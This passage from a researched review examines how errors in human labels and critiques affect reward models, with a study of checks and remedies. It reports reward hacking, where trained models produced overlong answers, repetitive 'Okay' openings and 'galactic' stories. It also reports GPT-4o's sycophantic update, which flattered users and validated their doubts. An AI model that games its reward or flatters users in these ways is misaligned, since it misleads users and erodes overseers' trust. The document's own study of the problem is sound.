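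They give two main reasons for the shape of the curve. The first is selection for noise. If quality and error both follow bell curves with equal variance, an answer that scores four points above average is, on average, only two points better, and the other two points are error. The reward therefore overstates the improvement, but quality should still go up.

The second reason explains the fall, because optimisation pushes the language model towards answers unlike any that the annotators compared. For example, if none of the answers they saw ran to more than a page, the longer one may have been better in every pair. The reward model would then give its highest scores to ten-page answers, although it has no evidence about answers of that length. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

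All the labels in this experiment were correct. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup cannot capture a further source of error in real training, where annotators may choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. A developer who relies on human labels faces both sources of error. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) added random noise to 25 per cent of the labels in a similar setup, and single reward models still showed clear over-optimisation.

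Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given number of labels can support. In their theoretical model, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted divergence from the original language model. Allowing more divergence than about $\log M$ gains nothing and risks chasing the reward model's mistakes. Extra data helps very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40 per cent.

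The pattern held when they added noise that changed 33.6 per cent of the labels, though the fit was somewhat looser. They suspect that such noise takes more comparisons to average out. Their noise mostly affected close pairs, as human error probably does, but it didn't consistently favour the worse answer. Noise-corrected losses, which adjust training for an estimated flip rate, also address this kind of error. A reward model supplied the labels, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, so the result gives no reassurance about a bias that all annotators share.

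### Over-optimisation with human labels

More recent experiments used reward models trained on people's preferences. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a current language model on two tasks, counselling and short stories. The reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' judgements for counselling and from readers' preferences for short stories. An outside benchmark measured quality on each task.

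| Task | Benchmark score at its peak | Benchmark score after 200 steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Counselling | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Creative writing | 58.9 | 54.8 |

The reward rose throughout both runs. The benchmark scores come from language models, so they may be unreliable, but scores from other judge models also fell on the counselling task.

The language model's habits are less open to doubt. In the counselling run, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. By the end of the other run, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

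The psychologists may have labelled every pair correctly. Baldo and colleagues remark that one reply starting with "Okay" is harmless, but it becomes a problem when most replies do. A preference label describes two replies to one message, so even an accurate label can't record a problem with the system as a whole, such as an opening that has become tiresome across a thousand conversations. Giving the reward model the language model's earlier replies in a conversation didn't prevent the decline.

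Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the counselling reward model. They collected examples of the habits it had encouraged, paired each with a well-scored reply without them, and added about 15,000 such pairs to the original set of about 30,000. The retrained model's accuracy on test pairs was 78.6 per cent, compared with 78.5 before. When they trained a language model against it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, mostly because of habits that hadn't appeared the first time. Test accuracy didn't predict this fall, just as it didn't predict the result in the R-Align study, where a language model collapsed when trained against a reward model that seemed as accurate as its rival.

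### Thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it made the model too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The GPT‑4o update introduced a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

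A thumbs-up, which is about as brief as a description can be, records that the user was pleased but not why, so praise for a correct answer looks identical to praise for a comforting one. If users reward agreement even slightly more often than correction, the error is a shared bias, and ChatGPT's enormous number of users would have made the estimate more precise without removing that bias.

OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, but none tracked sycophancy specifically. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, though the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A bias in those ratings would have affected the training and the trial in the same direction, so a good result was weak evidence that the training had gone well. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals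 from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The company finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see the behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The ratings may not fully explain the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It published no experiment that removed only the ratings.

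Shapira and colleagues conjecture that users' ratings lead to more sycophancy than hired annotators' ratings. A user who holds a false belief both writes the prompt and judges the reply, so an answer that repeats the mistake will seem correct to the person rating it. An independent annotator may not share the belief. Testing this conjecture would require both groups to rate the same replies to the same mistaken prompts.

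## Detecting unreliable descriptions

Wu could tell a corrupted reward model from a clean one, but only after training both. Developers can check the descriptions themselves before any training, which takes fewer resources. They can test whether annotators agree with one another, whether each annotator is consistent, whether a description fits the output, and whether a person wrote it. A false description can pass most of these checks, so developers need to know which errors each one can reveal.

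### Agreement between annotators

Two annotators who label at random still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used kappa to compare a language model's verdicts with people's. In the benchmark, AI agents work through long data-analysis tasks, and the model judges whether each answer matches a reference answer. Three people rejudged 450 of the answers, 150 each, without seeing the model's verdicts.

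| | Person: wrong | Person: right | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model: wrong | 212 | 9 | 221 |
| Model: right | 22 | 207 | 229 |
| Total | 234 | 216 | 450 |

The model and the people agreed on 419 answers, so $p_o=0.931$. By chance, both would have chosen "wrong" in $0.491\times0.520=0.255$ of cases and "right" in $0.509\times0.480=0.244$. The expected chance agreement $p_e$ is therefore about 0.500, and kappa is $0.431/0.500\approx0.86$.

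Kappa does not measure the direction of the disagreements. The model accepted 22 answers that people rejected and rejected nine that people accepted, but kappa would be the same if those two counts were swapped.

The correction for chance matters most when a flaw is rare. Suppose two annotators check 100 answers for a dangerous error. Each flags four, but they have only one in common. They agree on 94 per cent of the answers, mostly because there are 93 that neither flagged, and kappa is only 0.22.

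For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues measured annotator agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw preferences. It rose to 0.843 after they kept only the three most similar annotations for each task and dropped the 10 per cent of tasks on which those three were more than two points apart. Dropping the tasks whose average preference rounded to zero, which made up 22 per cent of the samples, raised it to 0.878.

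Selecting annotations for their agreement automatically raises kappa, whether or not the labels improve. Suppose five annotators each toss a coin to decide which of two answers is better. At least three of them must make the same choice, so keeping the three most similar labels for each pair of answers raises kappa from about 0 to 1, even though the labels are still random.

Selecting the three most similar reports can also remove the only ones that mention a problem. If five annotators review the program that deletes the newest backup, and each independently spots the bug with probability 0.36, as in the earlier example, the probability that at most two of them spot it is 0.75. In all those cases, the three most similar reports come from people who missed the bug, so the reports agree perfectly but are wrong.

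The filtering did seem to help. Wang and colleagues retrained their best Bradley-Terry reward model with the widely spread tasks put back, and its RewardBench score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. Using every annotation instead of the three most similar lowered it to 92.3. The drop was larger on Chat-Hard, from 85.7 to 82.2, so removing contested tasks apparently didn't make the model worse at close comparisons. These scores are better evidence for the filter than the rise in kappa, because RewardBench's labels don't depend on which annotations the researchers kept.

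*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a related collection of written feedback and edits. When the researchers inspected early feedback, they found that outliers tended to be mistaken, as when one annotator called an answer slightly helpful and four called it perfectly helpful. But a flaw that only one person noticed would produce the same pattern, so it would be safer to have someone check a sample of the outliers before discarding them.

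### Consistency over time

A single annotator can also give inconsistent answers. Ghafouri and colleagues place responses on a scale from non-attitudes, which people give because the form requires an answer, to genuine preferences. Constructed preferences fall between the two. People form these on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and they carry some information but may change if the question is reworded. A fourth category, measurement artifacts, covers faults in the process, such as an annotator misreading the task.

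They propose four diagnostics.

| What the annotator sees | What an inconsistent response suggests |
|---|---|
| The same item at a later date | A non-attitude |
| The same question in different words | A constructed preference |
| The same two answers in the opposite order | Little effort, or too much weight on the first answer |
| Different items that involve the same value | No settled position on that value |

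Checking whether annotators repeat their own ratings cannot reveal that they apply different standards. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can still give an output the same rating every time. Detecting this difference requires other methods, such as asking annotators how they understand the question.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first diagnostic to PRISM, a data set in which people score chatbot responses out of 100. They found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points between occasions. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as a reply to "Hello". They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they selected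 these cases for their inconsistency, the figures don't measure how common inconsistency is.

Their broader figure for PRISM, 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, probably overstates the problem. They matched the pairs by prompt similarity, and only 65 of the 136 had identical responses. Some of the others may reflect the annotator's preference between two different answers rather than inconsistency.

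For the second diagnostic, the researchers used PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. On three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, 16.7 per cent of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request with different technical terms. These results depend on the researchers' judgement that the prompts meant the same thing, and three pairs can't represent harmful prompts in general.

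They then tested what happens when a project removes inconsistent annotators, this time using a different measure:

$$\text{inconsistency}=\frac{\text{variance of a person's ratings within one theme}}{\text{variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings}}.$$

One way to measure an annotator's consistency is to divide the variance of their ratings within a theme (a type of harm, such as a threat to privacy) by the average variance of random sets of their ratings. If someone's privacy ratings have a variance of 200 and random sets average 400, the ratio is 0.5, and a lower ratio means more consistent ratings. The half of annotators with lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority label, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6 per cent of prompts.

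This is a large effect, but it doesn't show that the new labels are better. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, using only the more consistent half flipped 17 labels, but using only the less consistent half also flipped 11. The consistency measure is also questionable, because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in harm. An annotator who gives 5 to a question about hiding their own address and 95 to a request for a stranger's address may be making a sensible distinction, but could look less consistent than someone who gives every privacy prompt 90 and varies on other themes. Removing people who make such distinctions might partly explain why the remaining annotators find prompts more harmful.

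Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether filtering or weighting annotators in this way improves reward models. They also found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency, and found no separate group of bad annotators. Developers therefore have to measure consistency during the work rather than rely on screening applicants.

For the simplest version, the researchers suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. At $0.50 per annotation, repeating 5 per cent of 10,000 annotations would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

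Asking an annotator to describe the same output twice is a good way to detect random answers but a poor way to detect flaws the annotator consistently misses. If an annotator reports the backup bug with probability $r$ on each occasion, two independent reports match with probability $r^2+(1-r)^2$. An annotator who spots the bug half the time gives matching reports in 50 per cent of cases, while one who spots it 5 per cent of the time does so in 90.5 per cent, which makes the worse annotator look much more reliable.

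### Labelling blind or reviewing a label

A checker can either label the output from scratch or review the existing label. Reviewing is faster, but the existing label may influence the checker, an effect known as anchoring.

Xu and colleagues ran two studies to check error labels written by a model. When an agent answered a question wrongly, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, labeled the type of error, such as forgetting an earlier instruction or relying on an earlier wrong result. In the blind study, people chose an error type without seeing Codex's label. In the review study, they saw the label and its supporting evidence, and corrected the label if they disagreed.

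| Measure | Blind labelling | Review of Codex's label |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number of cases | 200 | 200 |
| Agreement with Codex | 81.5% | 89.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

(Macro-F1 gives each error type equal weight, so it falls sharply when people and Codex disagree about the rare ones.)

Anchoring would explain why agreement was higher in the review study. If it accounts for the whole difference, seeing the label turned about 41 per cent of likely disagreements into agreement ($7.5/18.5$). Agreement in the TREC study was also higher when people saw GPT-4o's label first.

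The difference has other possible explanations. The evidence shown to reviewers may have helped them find the right answer. Their question was also easier, since a borderline error can have two appropriate labels, but a blind annotator has to choose one. With 200 cases in each study, the difference could plausibly be from about 1 to 14 percentage points.

The two studies also used different samples. The review study's researchers tried to cover every error type and included cases that were hard to classify. Chance agreement, calculated from the published figures, was about 25 per cent in the blind study and 14 per cent in the review study. Cases in the second sample must therefore have been spread more evenly across the error types, which by itself would raise kappa. The hard cases should have lowered agreement, so the true effect of anchoring could be larger or smaller than the gap suggests.

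A cleaner experiment would randomly assign the same cases to blind labelling or review, and include some deliberately false labels in the review group. If reviewers accept a share $g$ of the false labels and never reject a correct one, their overall acceptance rate $A$ implies that the share of correct labels is

$$a=\frac{A-g}{1-g}.$$

With $A=0.89$ and $g=0.4$, only about 82 per cent of the labels are correct. Without the planted labels, a supervisor who reviews annotators' work can't tell whether a batch is accurate or merely persuasive.

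### Comparing the text with the output

Researchers can measure agreement and consistency without reading the justifications or critiques. Other tests use the content and so come closer to measuring faithfulness, but few of them have had a full trial on human descriptions.

One check is whether the text supports the label. Wang and colleagues did a basic version of this on HelpSteer2-Preference by looking in each justification for a sentence that named the better response. They found that 7.6 per cent of the justifications had no such sentence. Some listed strengths and weaknesses without comparing the responses, and others claimed that the two were equally good, which wasn't an option on the form. The researchers discarded all of these justifications.

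A stricter version, only a proposal for these data, would delete the sentence that states the verdict and ask someone else to infer the label from the rest. This would catch the guidelines' example that praises "the style and formatting of the better response" without saying which response that is, but it would miss a false reason that clearly favours one side, such as a claim that the Spain answer gives the correct date.

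Justifications also can't be relied on to show influences that annotators leave out. Wang and colleagues had a language model check the justifications for 24 factors that might sway people. Stylistic qualities, such as politeness or persuasiveness, appeared in 5.9 per cent of them, and how well a response matched the user's writing style or beliefs appeared in 1.4 per cent. The researchers inferred that their guidelines had kept annotators focused on substance. That may be right, but annotators may also have been swayed by factors they didn't mention. In Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, position influenced shoppers' choices, but none of the shoppers mentioned it.

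Another test is whether a reader can pick out the described output from several similar ones. Suppose the reader sees a critique and four programs. If a share $s$ of critiques are specific enough to identify the right program and the reader guesses on the rest, the reader will be right in a share $s+(1-s)/4$ of cases. A score of 70 per cent would therefore mean that 60 per cent of the critiques were specific enough. Wu came close to this test by sorting the justifications in the choice blindness experiment according to the answer they matched.

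The choice of alternatives largely determines the result. The description "the program with the helpful comments" identifies one program out of four if the others have no comments, but it doesn't help a ranker. Comparing the backup program with a corrected copy that is otherwise identical would be a much better test, because readers could tell them apart only from a critique that mentions the sorting direction.

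Developers could also change a key fact in an output and see whether the description changes. For example, they could show some annotators an answer that names Spain as the winner and others the same answer with "England" substituted. Faithful critiques of the two versions should differ. Critiques should stay the same when only something irrelevant, such as tone, changes, but Hosking's experiment with crowd workers showed that they don't always.

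Deliberately changing key facts has a major advantage over the other tests, because the developer knows what the annotator should have noticed. The share of planted errors that annotators report estimates $r$, the reporting rate in the earlier formula for a ranker's accuracy. The share of clean copies in which they report the same error estimates $f$. With 100 planted errors and a reporting rate of 60 per cent, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a group that notices most errors from one that misses most.

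Errors planted to test annotators may be easier to find than natural ones. When a language model makes a mistake, the rest of its answer is often consistent with the mistake. An answer edited to name England as the winner of a match might still describe Spain's winning goal, so the annotator would notice the contradiction without knowing who won.

### Acting on a critique

If a critique correctly identifies a serious flaw, someone who follows it should be able to improve the output. The feedback-and-edit data in HelpSteer3 come closest to testing this. Three to five annotators wrote feedback on each answer. People from a separate pool then edited the answer using feedback from the three annotators who agreed most about how helpful the answer was. Each editor summarised their changes, and a language model checked whether the summary addressed each piece of feedback. Wang and colleagues left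 out any feedback that the summary didn't address.

Early in the project, many editors ignored the feedback and made the changes they thought necessary. The researchers inspected a sample of these disagreements and found that the feedback writers were right more often than the editors. They suspect that editors avoided finding problems that would create more work for them. Edits that ignored the feedback shortened answers by an average of 122 characters, whereas edits of the same answers that followed it lengthened them by 33.

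The inspection is some evidence that the feedback was accurate. The automatic check is weaker evidence because it shows only that the editor followed the feedback. If an annotator wrongly says that the Euro 2024 final took place in Munich, an editor who follows the feedback will make a correct answer worse, and the edit will pass the check. The procedure is also poor at finding omissions in the feedback. The project didn't send answers to editors if most annotators had called them perfectly helpful, so an answer whose flaws all the annotators overlooked would never be edited.

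The researchers measured an improvement when models generated the feedback and made the edits. They trained one editing model with feedback and another on the same data without it, then applied both to answers from the same language model. The feedback in the test came from a model that had learned from the human annotators.

| Answers | AlpacaEval 2.0 (easy prompts) | MT Bench (medium) | Arena Hard (hard) |
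|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before editing | 57.6 | 8.98 | 85.0 |
| After editing without feedback | 67.4 | 9.14 | 84.5 |
| After editing with feedback | 64.4 | 9.12 | 86.4 |

Feedback seemed to help on hard prompts and hurt on easy ones. The advantage on hard prompts was only 1.9 points, and each score has a margin of error of about 1.5. On easy prompts, editing without a critique produced most of the improvement, so comparing answers before and after editing would have overstated the feedback's effect.

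In a small human evaluation, people compared the original answers with those from a larger version of the system, which generated many drafts and pieces of feedback. In 44 usable comparisons, they preferred the new answer 16 times and the original seven times, and rated the two about the same 21 times. If the system made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eleven. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of choosing among several drafts.

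A direct test of human critiques would need three editors to revise each answer, one with the real critique, one with a critique of a different answer, and one with no critique. Raters who didn't know which critique each editor had received would then compare the revisions. Even this test would measure usefulness more than faithfulness. For example, "The explanation needs an example" could prompt a better answer even if the annotator had overlooked an example in the original.

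### Who wrote the description

The tests above assume that a person wrote the description, but some annotators paste in text from a language model. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) repeated an earlier task in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk summarised abstracts. They combined keystroke records with a classifier for machine-written text and estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model.

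*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimates the prevalence of language model use at around 30 per cent on a summarisation task when workers received no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. Both estimates are now old, and Veselovsky and colleagues caution that the result may not apply to tasks that language models do less well than summarising, so neither is a reliable estimate of the current rate in preference annotation.

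Machine-written descriptions can inflate the results of other reliability checks. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* found that they were of high quality but resembled one another. Two annotators who paste in text from the same model will probably agree, which raises kappa without adding an independent judgment.

Text written by a language model may still be accurate. When the researchers asked workers not to use language models, the summaries contained fewer of the keywords that carried essential information. Enforcing a ban might therefore produce worse descriptions for a developer who needs good coverage. But developers who pay for human judgement to check or correct models need to know when a model supplied the judgement instead.

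An imperfect detector can estimate what share of descriptions are machine-written if the developer knows its error rates. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of machine-written texts and wrongly flags 10 per cent of human ones. If it flags 34 per cent of all texts, the true share $x$ satisfies $0.9x+0.1(1-x)=0.34$, so $x=0.3$. In practice, the developer would need to measure the error rates on the same task and with the models that annotators currently use. A justification of 10 to 50 words also gives little evidence of whether a machine wrote it.

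Accusing individuals is riskier, because with the same detector 21 per cent of the flagged texts would come from people who had followed the rules. If a ban then halved the use of language models to 15 per cent, that share would rise to 39 per cent, because there would be fewer machine-written texts to catch and more human ones to flag by mistake. Keystroke records can provide separate evidence, but they are not conclusive, because an annotator may paste in their own notes or retype a model's answer.

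Preference labels contain no text to examine, so if an annotator asks a chatbot which answer is better and clicks on its choice, the label will look like any other.

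## Reducing the error

The right remedy depends on why the descriptions are wrong. Extra annotators reduce the mistakes that people make independently. Shared mistakes require better working conditions or help from a model. Other remedies change only how the reward model learns from the descriptions.

### More annotators

Suppose each annotator chooses the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do, which has a probability of

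$$3\times0.2^2\times0.8+0.2^3=0.096+0.008=0.104.$$

If annotators make errors independently, using the majority vote of three instead of one annotator's judgement triples the cost and cuts the error rate from 20 to 10.4 per cent. A majority vote of five would be wrong 5.8 per cent of the time.

The same 20 per cent error rate could have a different cause. A confident tone might mislead every annotator on the same one pair in ten, while each annotator errs independently on 11.1 per cent of the rest. A majority of three would then be wrong on all of the misleading pairs and 3.4 per cent of the others, or 13.1 per cent overall. Adding more annotators couldn't bring the rate below 10 per cent.

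Real annotators seem to share some of their errors, which limits the gain from combining their judgements. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had online workers check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by the language model Gemini. Individual workers were right 75.1 per cent of the time. The most common verdict on each sentence, from an average of 5.5 workers, was right 80.6 per cent of the time. Five workers with independent errors would have reached about 90 per cent, so most of the workers checking certain sentences must have misjudged them.

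Labelling the same pair repeatedly may not be the best use of a training-data budget, even when errors are independent. A flip rate of $e$ shrinks an answer's lead by a factor of $1-2e$, so a noisy label is worth roughly $(1-2e)^2$ of a clean one. At 20 per cent, single labels on three different pairs are worth $3\times0.6^2=1.08$ clean labels, while the majority of three labels on one pair is worth $0.792^2\approx0.63$. This assumes that the reward model can learn the same thing from any of the pairs. Repeated labels are more valuable in a test set, where each verdict has to be right.

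### Better working conditions

Using specialists reduces error when annotators lack the necessary knowledge. The comparison of translators and crowd workers using the same scale is the closest thing to a controlled test of this.

Giving people more time and tools is less certain to reduce errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI contractors reviewed short programs written by ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. They still missed many inserted bugs that language models caught. At that speed, reviewing 10,000 programs would take more than 8,000 hours.

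McAleese and colleagues think reviewers missed bugs mainly because they made too few comments. Gaps in knowledge, for example about a particular Python library, mattered less, and the difficulty of the bugs mattered least. If so, asking for more thorough reviews might help more than hiring better-qualified people.

Giving raters more information had a clearer benefit. Contractors comparing critiques of a program agreed more when they also had a description of a known bug in it. Models trained to write critiques using only comparisons on unmodified code, where raters had no such description, performed much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the lower agreement caused this.

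The critiques in this project also attach each comment to a quoted passage, so a supervisor can quickly check a comment such as "this sorts the files in the wrong direction" against the line it describes. General praise is harder to tie to a specific passage. McAleese and colleagues didn't test the same critiques without quotations, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Quoting works poorly for some flaws. A missing check for an empty folder has no line to quote, and McAleese and colleagues point out that a complex bug may be spread over many lines.

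*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for video captions. An annotator criticises a model's draft, and a model uses the critique to write the final caption. The critique has to be accurate, cover every error and explain how to fix each one. If it leaves something out, the final caption will contain a mistake, but the annotator has a second chance to notice it. An annotator who doesn't know that the caption is wrong will still approve it.

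### Help from a model's critique

People can often confirm a flaw more easily than they can find it. In the earlier example, an annotator who checked the sorting step half the time reported the backup bug in 36 per cent of cases. If a critique names the step, the annotator will almost certainly check it, and the rate doubles to 72 per cent. If the assistant's critiques name the step 70 per cent of the time, the overall rate is $0.7\times0.72+0.3\times0.36\approx0.61$. This assumes that the annotator searches just as hard when the assistant has missed the bug.

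In an early test at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*) had labellers look for faults in summaries of long passages. The labellers worked either alone or with eight critiques from a language model, which they could adopt with a click. Some summaries contained a flaw that their writers had deliberately made hard to detect. Those writers later judged whether the labellers had found the flaw and whether the labellers' other criticisms were valid.

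| Result on the misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---:|---:|
| Labellers found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Labellers without help had no time limit and were told to take long enough to cover every possible criticism at least nine times in ten, but they missed the planted flaw nearly three-quarters of the time. Labellers with help took only slightly longer, mostly because they wrote more critiques. The validity figures suggest that they did not accept suggestions carelessly, since they would then have submitted more false criticisms.

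McAleese and colleagues extended the method to code with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that they trained to write critiques. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into a program and described the bug. They were supposed to check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the program, and a reward model was trained on the rankings. CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than the contractors did. On naturally occurring ChatGPT errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time.

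CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Critiques with more claims were more likely to catch the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique and deleted or added comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews contained fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT's, but more than reviews people wrote without help.

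Invented flaws can cancel the benefit of finding real ones. A ranker that relies on reports of a flaw orders $(1+r-f)/2$ of pairs correctly, where $f$ is the rate of false reports. If help raises $r$ from 0.36 to 0.61 but also raises $f$ from 0.05 to 0.30, accuracy stays at 65.5 per cent. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would be best for RLHF, because they didn't train a language model on the assisted labels. They also warn that critics could introduce consistent new biases, which would be worse for training than the scattered errors the critics remove.

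They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated "flawless", and people reviewed the answers in which it reported a problem. In 24 per cent of these reviews, people agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second annotators gave similarly low ratings to only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. But the two groups of answers differed, because CriticGPT had already selected the suspicious ones for the first group. If it reported problems in a quarter of all the answers, 24 per cent of those would also be 6 per cent of the total. CriticGPT is evidently useful for choosing which answers to recheck, but the comparison can't establish that people judge the same answer better with its help.

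### Relying on the assistant too much

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, recommends giving human raters AI assistance. It also warns that a rater who receives the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it, which would remove much of the reason for using a human rater.

Jain and colleagues tested an assistant that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Workers relied on the assistant too much when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. When they saw only the search results and quotations, the help improved their accuracy if the assistant was right and did not reduce it if the assistant was wrong.

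The researchers also divided the work according to the assistant's confidence. Alone, the assistant judged 87.7 per cent of the sentences correctly. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was correct 60.5 per cent of the time, while the workers' majority vote was correct 71.3 per cent of the time. Giving those 280 sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent, and showing the people evidence raised it to 91.3 per cent. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences, which slightly inflates the result, but a range of other thresholds also gave higher accuracy than the assistant alone.

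As workers gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate. A developer would have to keep testing whether the assistance still works, which adds to its cost.

Later studies found that people also over-relied on AI in other tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two best answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it had answered wrongly, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. When the model was wrong, 61 per cent of participants adopted its suggestion.

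The largest test, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), included 416 people and 3,957 questions about topics such as deception, bias and unsafe actions by AI agents. Three people judged each question without help. Others either saw three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, in random order with a reason for each, or used Gemini, which split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it gave with high confidence. The table gives the accuracy of the three people's most common answer.

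| Measure | Three answers from Sonnet | Smaller questions from Gemini |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy without help when the model was wrong (%) | 36.7 | 36.2 |
| Accuracy with help when the model was wrong (%) | 20.6 | 21.8 |
| Change when the model was right (points) | +7.3 | +11.5 |
| Change over all questions (points) | −0.8 | +2.0 |

With help, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the 65.3 per cent of questions that Sonnet alone answered correctly and fell by 16.1 points on the other 34.7 per cent. The overall change was small ($0.653\times7.3-0.347\times16.1\approx-0.8$ points), but the loss matters more than the gain because people add nothing by agreeing with Sonnet when it is right. These are observational comparisons, so the help may not have caused the whole difference. The assistants also couldn't search the web, which put them at a disadvantage on factual questions.

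Offering alternatives to the model's top answer did little to prevent over-reliance. On a set of questions about deception, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time, even though they couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top one.

Dividing the work between people and models also did worse here than in the fact-checking study. Unaided people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 per cent of questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have been right on 78 per cent. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Even with the best rule for each, the average result was 0.3 points below that of the better source alone. People and models make different mistakes, but a model's confidence often doesn't indicate which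 of them is right.

A reviewer is probably less likely to defer to a model when they have information it lacked. In the Counsel project, Pisupati and colleagues let reviewers read an agent's whole run, while the model judges had flagged each step without access to later ones. Asking reviewers for their own verdict before showing them the critique should also help, though it requires two judgements instead of one.

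### Critiques without human writers

A developer can also have a language model write the text instead of an annotator. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, added a model-written critique to each answer and trained a reward model to score the two together. People still supplied the preference labels. The reward model needs a new critique for every answer it scores, which makes it slower and more expensive to use.

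The researchers trained three starting models on about 5,000 pairs, using several critique writers. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions.

| Starting model | No critiques (%) | Critiques from LLaMA2-7B-Chat (%) | Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA2-7B | 54.5 | 43.1 | 75.0 |
| Command 35B | 71.8 | 73.9 | 85.3 |
| Command R, which had already learned from preference data | 90.3 | 74.5 | 87.1 |

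Good critiques helped the weaker starting models considerably. Poor critiques sometimes did serious harm, and Command R did best on these questions without any critiques. Ye and colleagues estimate that a pair with strong critiques is worth about 40 ordinary pairs, because 5,000 pairs with such critiques did better than 200,000 without critiques. That ratio probably won't hold for a developer who already has a strong model or plenty of labels. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the critiques may contain false statements, and they didn't use the reward models to train a language model.

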